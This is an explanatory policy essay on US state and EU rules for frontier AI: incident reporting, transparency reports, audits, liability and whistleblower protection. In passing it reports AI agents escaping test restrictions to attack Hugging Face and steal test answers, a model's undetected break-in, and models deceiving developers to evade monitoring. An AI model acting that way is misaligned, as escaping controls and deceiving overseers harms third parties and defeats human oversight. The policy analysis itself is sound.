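Three US states have passed similar laws on the most advanced models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but its audits don't begin until 2028. All three apply to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and they put the heaviest duties on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

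The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American figure. The duties for these models began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Most of the leading US developers signed it, but Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

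| Rule | In force in December 2026? | What developers must report | To whom, and how fast | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay; the code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovery | $1 million per violation |
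| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, from January 2027 | As in California | The state's emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

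The American penalties are small for the companies they target. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, whereas 3% of its revenue would be $1.5 billion. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment cut New York's maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but the penalty sections in California and New York mention only large developers.

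SB 53 also addresses some of the problems with system cards. A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the day it releases a model, so customers should no longer have to wait weeks for one. If it removes anything from a published document, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as security allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and explain the change.

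In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Australia is planning binding rules, and in November its government said it would create a regulator and require companies to report AI breaches.

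### Seven kinds of remedy

Ezell and Bucknall list seven kinds of policy that could stop companies from mismanaging information about risk. The table matches each one to the decision it would affect and to the nearest existing rule.

| Policy option | What it changes | Nearest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Mandating experimentation | Whether a firm tests | The EU AI Act requires evaluations of models with systemic risk |
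| Improving scientific oversight | Whether the tests are any good | The EU AI Act requires state-of-the-art methods |
| Externalising risk assessments | Who does the testing | Illinois will require outside audits, but of compliance rather than of models |
| Limiting confidentiality protections | What a firm must tell | The state laws make developers justify redactions |
| Protecting people who report risks | The chance of exposure | California protects some employees |
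| Altering liability and immunity rules | What concealment costs | New EU product liability rules cover software |
| Expanding legal privileges | What it costs a firm to look | US pilots can report their own mistakes without penalty |

Some of these options conflict. Limiting confidentiality lets outsiders see more of a company's test results, while expanding privileges lets the company keep more of them out of court. To do both, a legislature would have to decide which records deserve protection.

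No rule in the table protects outside researchers who find flaws, such as a graduate student working at home. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours for outside evaluators, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harm. SB 53 cites their report and includes versions of the last two, but no safe harbour. A member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state, but the developer can still close that person's account.

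### A data leak that has harmed nobody

Suppose a developer tests its customer-service model 30,000 times before release, and in three of the tests, or one in 10,000, the model reveals a customer's stored details to the wrong person. The testers used invented customers, so the leaks harmed nobody.

The developer would not have to report this in California. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

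- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

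A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The risk must also involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime that the model commits without human supervision, or a model escaping control. A chatbot that leaks data doesn't meet this definition, so the law doesn't require a report. New York's and Illinois's laws won't require one either, because they use the same definitions.

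The developer could also leave the leak out of its transparency report, which has to summarise only its assessments of catastrophic risk. All three laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but omitting the leak would not break that rule.

Under the EU AI Act, an incident counts as serious only if it has led to harm, such as an injury, damage to property or a breach of people's fundamental rights, so a flaw that has so far affected only invented customers does not qualify. However, the Act requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A developer that knew about the leak and sold the model to the shoe shop's vendor would arguably have to tell the vendor. This is the closest any of these AI laws comes to a duty to disclose the flaw.

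The answer changes once real customers use the model. At a million uses a day, it will leak about 100 times daily, and the only evidence that nobody has been harmed will be that nobody has complained. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, gives a company 72 hours to tell the authorities about a breach of personal data, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the developer handles the data on the shop's behalf, it must tell the shop without undue delay. US states also have breach laws, but they mostly cover particular kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers.

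A developer can therefore keep the leak from every regulator if it finds the leak a week before release, but may have three days to report it if it finds it a week after. Privacy law gives the developer a good reason to fix the leak before release but doesn't ensure that customers learn about a leak the developer could only partly fix.

### Whether the attack on Hugging Face was reportable

Even a real attack may fall outside the state laws. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that OpenAI arguably would not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply.

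The agents got round their restrictions to steal the answers to a test, which might count as deceiving OpenAI. But they might also have been using every available means to complete the task, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking skills in a sealed environment, so it was probably not meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Any improvement in a model's abilities could increase that risk a little, and Arnold and Llerena thought the attack fell far short of mass injury.

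They object that the government would often have to investigate an incident to decide whether it meets these conditions, even though a report is meant to supply the information for an investigation. They would require a report when an incident would change how the government or the public understands the risks, and would include the theft of a model or loss of control over it even if nobody was hurt.

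The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to file such reports, warns that a reporting rule can be too narrow for oversight or too broad to act on. An emergency office that received 5,000 reports of rude chatbots might overlook the one about a stolen model. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring short reports for a broad range of incidents and detailed reports only for the worst ones.

According to the National Law Review, New York's original RAISE Act had a broader definition that included unauthorised use of a frontier model and critical failures of technical or administrative controls. The attack on Hugging Face would have fitted that definition more easily. The legislature repealed this version before it took effect and adopted California's definition.

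These laws require little detail in incident reports. California requires the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list details that such a report would omit about the Hugging Face incident, such as how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions the agents had and how long OpenAI took to notice. They want agencies to have the power to decide what reports must include and to investigate.

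The laws don't require the developer to tell the victim either. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August. If California's rule had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the breach by 27 August, and a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August. OpenAI didn't email the Australian government until 10 September. But the report would have gone to California's emergency office, which could have passed it to other state agencies and the US federal government, and the Australian agency responsible for the website might still have heard nothing.

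### Reporting duties and the incentive to test

In the economists' models, a company that must disclose whatever it finds has less reason to look. The three state laws weaken this effect by keeping incident reports confidential. They exempt the reports from public-records requests and give the public only anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2027 in California. A developer can therefore report an incident without necessarily losing customers, but customers can't use the report to avoid a bad product, which was the main benefit of disclosure in those models.

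Companies still have reasons to avoid producing information they would have to report, because a report can bring questions from officials and lead to an investigation. Arnold and Llerena, like the economists, warn that if a company has to report the results of its risk assessments but no rule sets a minimum standard for them, it has an incentive to assess less rigorously or not at all.

California's 15-day deadline begins when the developer discovers an incident. Anthropic didn't notice its model's January break-in until August, so even if the law had covered that incident, the 15 days would not have started for seven months. Illinois's 72-hour deadline will begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, and New York has a similar rule. These rules stop a company from delaying its report by putting off a formal conclusion, but the deadline still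 doesn't begin until somebody looks at the logs.

The obvious remedy is a duty to test, but the state laws impose only a weak one. A large developer must describe how it assesses catastrophic risks and then do what it described, but it decides what the description says. A developer that promises 30,000 attempts to break a model and makes 29,000 has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and makes 300 may not have. This gives developers an incentive to make vague promises, although a developer that replaces a precise promise with a vague one must explain the change publicly.

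The EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, so they can't comply without looking for failures.

Regulators would then have to decide how much testing is enough. A test of 3,000 attempts has only a 26% chance of revealing a flaw that appears once in 10,000 uses, while 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance. If a rule required 3,000 attempts, a company could stop there and truthfully tell customers it had met the legal standard. Regulators also can't require tests they haven't thought of. A list of required tests written in early 2025 might well have left out sycophancy, since OpenAI didn't test for it before releasing its GPT-4o update.

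The timing of required reports also affects how carefully companies test. Arnold and Llerena cite an argument by METR and other evaluators that reporting at regular intervals, rather than at each launch, removes some of the pressure to finish an assessment before the release date. The state laws already require regular summaries for internal use, every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that a company doesn't appear worse than others because it looked harder for problems.

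Reports help only if someone capable reads them. Arnold and Llerena find it confusing that some states restrict sharing companies' internal-use assessments, which may contain the most important information about national security. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to share incident reports, but their sharing provisions don't mention these assessments. New York's office may share both with other government bodies.

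### What the Illinois audits will check

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of large AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, the Washington Examiner reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*. From 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published.

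The auditor will check whether the developer has followed its framework and published what the law requires. It will also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the framework. This could reveal that a safety officer lacks the authority to do the job. But the law doesn't require the auditor to look for flaws in the model. An auditor could honestly certify a developer whose model leaks data once in 10,000 uses if the developer's framework doesn't mention leaks.

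The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. SB 315 requires it to send the redacted copy to the state too, and also lets it redact what the state asks to see. Officials may have to judge whether a redaction is justified without seeing the redacted text. The auditor will have seen that text, so a legislature could improve the law with a small amendment requiring the auditor to state whether each redaction protects a secret or only the company's reputation.

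A federal standard could eventually replace some of these duties. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois must designate any federal rules on incident reports, risk reduction or audits that are at least equivalent to its own, and developers can then follow those instead. California and New York have similar provisions for incident reports. These provisions would save developers from filing the same report several times, and would not weaken the state rules as long as the federal ones really were as strict.

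### Test records in court

The Ford Pinto case is the best-known example of how test records can count against a company. In 1972 another car hit a Pinto from behind, and the fire killed the driver and badly burned a 13-year-old passenger. The passenger's lawyers showed the jury that Ford's crash tests had revealed the weakness of the fuel system. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, but the judge reduced this to $3.5 million.

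Ford would have done better to act on its test results, but a cautious lawyer could take the case as a reason to advise companies against running such tests. That advice is most tempting when a company can't fully fix the problems it finds, as is often true of AI.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw. If the developer doesn't test for it, the flaw will cost the developer $5 million in damages. If it does test, it can repair most of the flaw and reduce the damages to $2 million, but a jury that sees the test report will add $6 million because the company knew about the rest. On average, the developer will pay $1 million in damages if it doesn't test and $1.6 million, plus the price of the test, if it does. If the jury never saw the report, testing would reduce the average damages to $0.4 million, and the victims would suffer less harm.

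Developers gain less from not knowing about defects under strict liability. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive imposes it for defective products, including software, put on the market after 8 December 2026. A developer may be able to escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not by showing that it never looked. If a developer refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective. Leaked details alone don't count as damage under the directive, so a customer in the data-leak example would have to sue under privacy law instead.

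Victims elsewhere may struggle to prove what went wrong inside a developer. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) warns that in healthcare, a hospital can document how its staff used an AI tool, but even a well-documented problem may not lead to accountability if nobody can see how the maker developed the tool. The paper proposes requiring developers to keep clear documents that link their development practices to safety outcomes, which would make it harder for them to protect themselves by keeping no records.

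### Protecting findings made in good faith

US law already protects some efforts to make products safer. In federal courts, plaintiffs can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the product was defective, because otherwise companies might put off repairs. This rule usually doesn't protect the test that showed a repair was needed. Companies can also commission tests through their lawyers and claim legal privilege, but privilege covers communications with the lawyers, not the underlying facts.

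Legal protection can also hide wrongdoing. The judge in the 2006 racketeering case against the cigarette companies found that their lawyers had made baseless privilege claims to shelter documents. If every AI test record were secret, a developer could find a dangerous flaw, do nothing, and face the same damages as a company that never knew about it. In the example above, the developer would have no reason to pay for a repair that cost more than the $3 million it saved in damages, even if the harm to people outside the lawsuit was much larger.

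Attaching conditions to legal protection could reduce this risk, as it does in aviation. If a US pilot accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally waive the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. An AI version might keep a test report out of court only if the developer promptly sent it to a regulator, warned the customers at risk and started fixing the flaw. Victims could still prove the flaw from other evidence, such as their own tests of the model.

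*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes shielding developers that join a system of private oversight from negligence and similar claims when a user misuses a model. They would remain liable for harm from their own use of models and under laws such as those on consumer protection. In a weaker version, the court would presume that the developer was not at fault unless the victim proved otherwise.

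The neighbour who breathes toxic gas made with a chatbot's instructions would lose most from the full shield, because the person who made the gas may have no money to pay damages. The proposal gives developers less reason to look for the short-story flaw voluntarily, so its value depends on whether the private overseers make them look. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, took a similar approach in its original form. State-approved private bodies would certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in court. The bill was not in force in December 2026.

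### Whistleblowers

An employee who reports a hidden flaw raises the chance of exposure without a government inspection. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, or from making contracts that prevent such reports. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager.

Several details make this protection stronger than a company's promise. A large developer must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the reporting employee monthly updates on the investigation. Directors and officers see the reports every quarter, except for anyone a report accuses. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover her lawyer's fees if she wins.

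The protection covers few people, however. It applies to a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on billing and overhears that the safety team hid a test result is not covered. The law doesn't mention contractors or former employees, and it doesn't protect reports to journalists.

California's general whistleblower law may still protect her, since it covers any employee who reasonably believes she is reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 expressly preserves this right, but many flaws don't violate any law. In the data-leak example, an engineer who told the attorney general about the leak before release would not be reporting a catastrophic risk, and very likely not a violation either. The employees who know most about ordinary failure modes therefore have the least protection.

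The amended RAISE Act contains no whistleblower section, although the original version forbade retaliation against employees who reported a serious risk. The Illinois law has stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but its definition of a covered employee is the same as California's. The EU's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors and former employees, and has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. It also protects someone who goes public after the authorities fail to act. But the whistleblower must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach, so the directive too may not help with a flaw that is legal.

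### Objections to mandates

Audits cost smaller companies a larger share of their revenue. A $2 million audit takes 0.4% of the revenue of a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion. The states therefore exempt smaller companies from audits and most other duties. But a small company can also build a dangerous model. SB 53 acknowledges this and says that further laws may be needed. The laws also don't apply to the many vendors and deployers that only build on or use other companies' models, so a business such as a shoe shop pays no compliance costs but learns little about those models' failures.

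Companies often meet a disclosure duty with standard phrases, as US companies do when they warn investors about AI. A developer could also write a framework that requires little of its staff. Regulators could instead ask for numbers, such as how many attempts testers made and how many succeeded. A developer could still choose easy tests, but readers could compare it with its competitors.

Mandates also create new places from which secrets can leak. A state office that holds reports on every leading developer is a good target for spies. The states respond by limiting access to the most sensitive reports, and Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on the developer's premises. These precautions make an auditor's work harder to check later. It is also hard to keep companies anonymous when there are so few developers. If California's first annual report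 describes a single incident at a company that had been in the news, readers will guess which company it was, so officials may choose to describe very little.

Finally, a developer may find a lenient auditor. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law also leaves unclear whether some ties count as a financial interest, such as Anthropic's joint business group with Accenture.

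AB 1405, another California bill introduced in 2025 and not in force in December 2026, would require AI auditors to register with the state and give people a way to report their misconduct. That might catch an auditor who takes a bribe, but would be less likely to catch one who is merely lenient. Repeat measurements exposed the lenient auditors in Gujarat, but none of the three state laws requires anyone to repeat an AI auditor's work.
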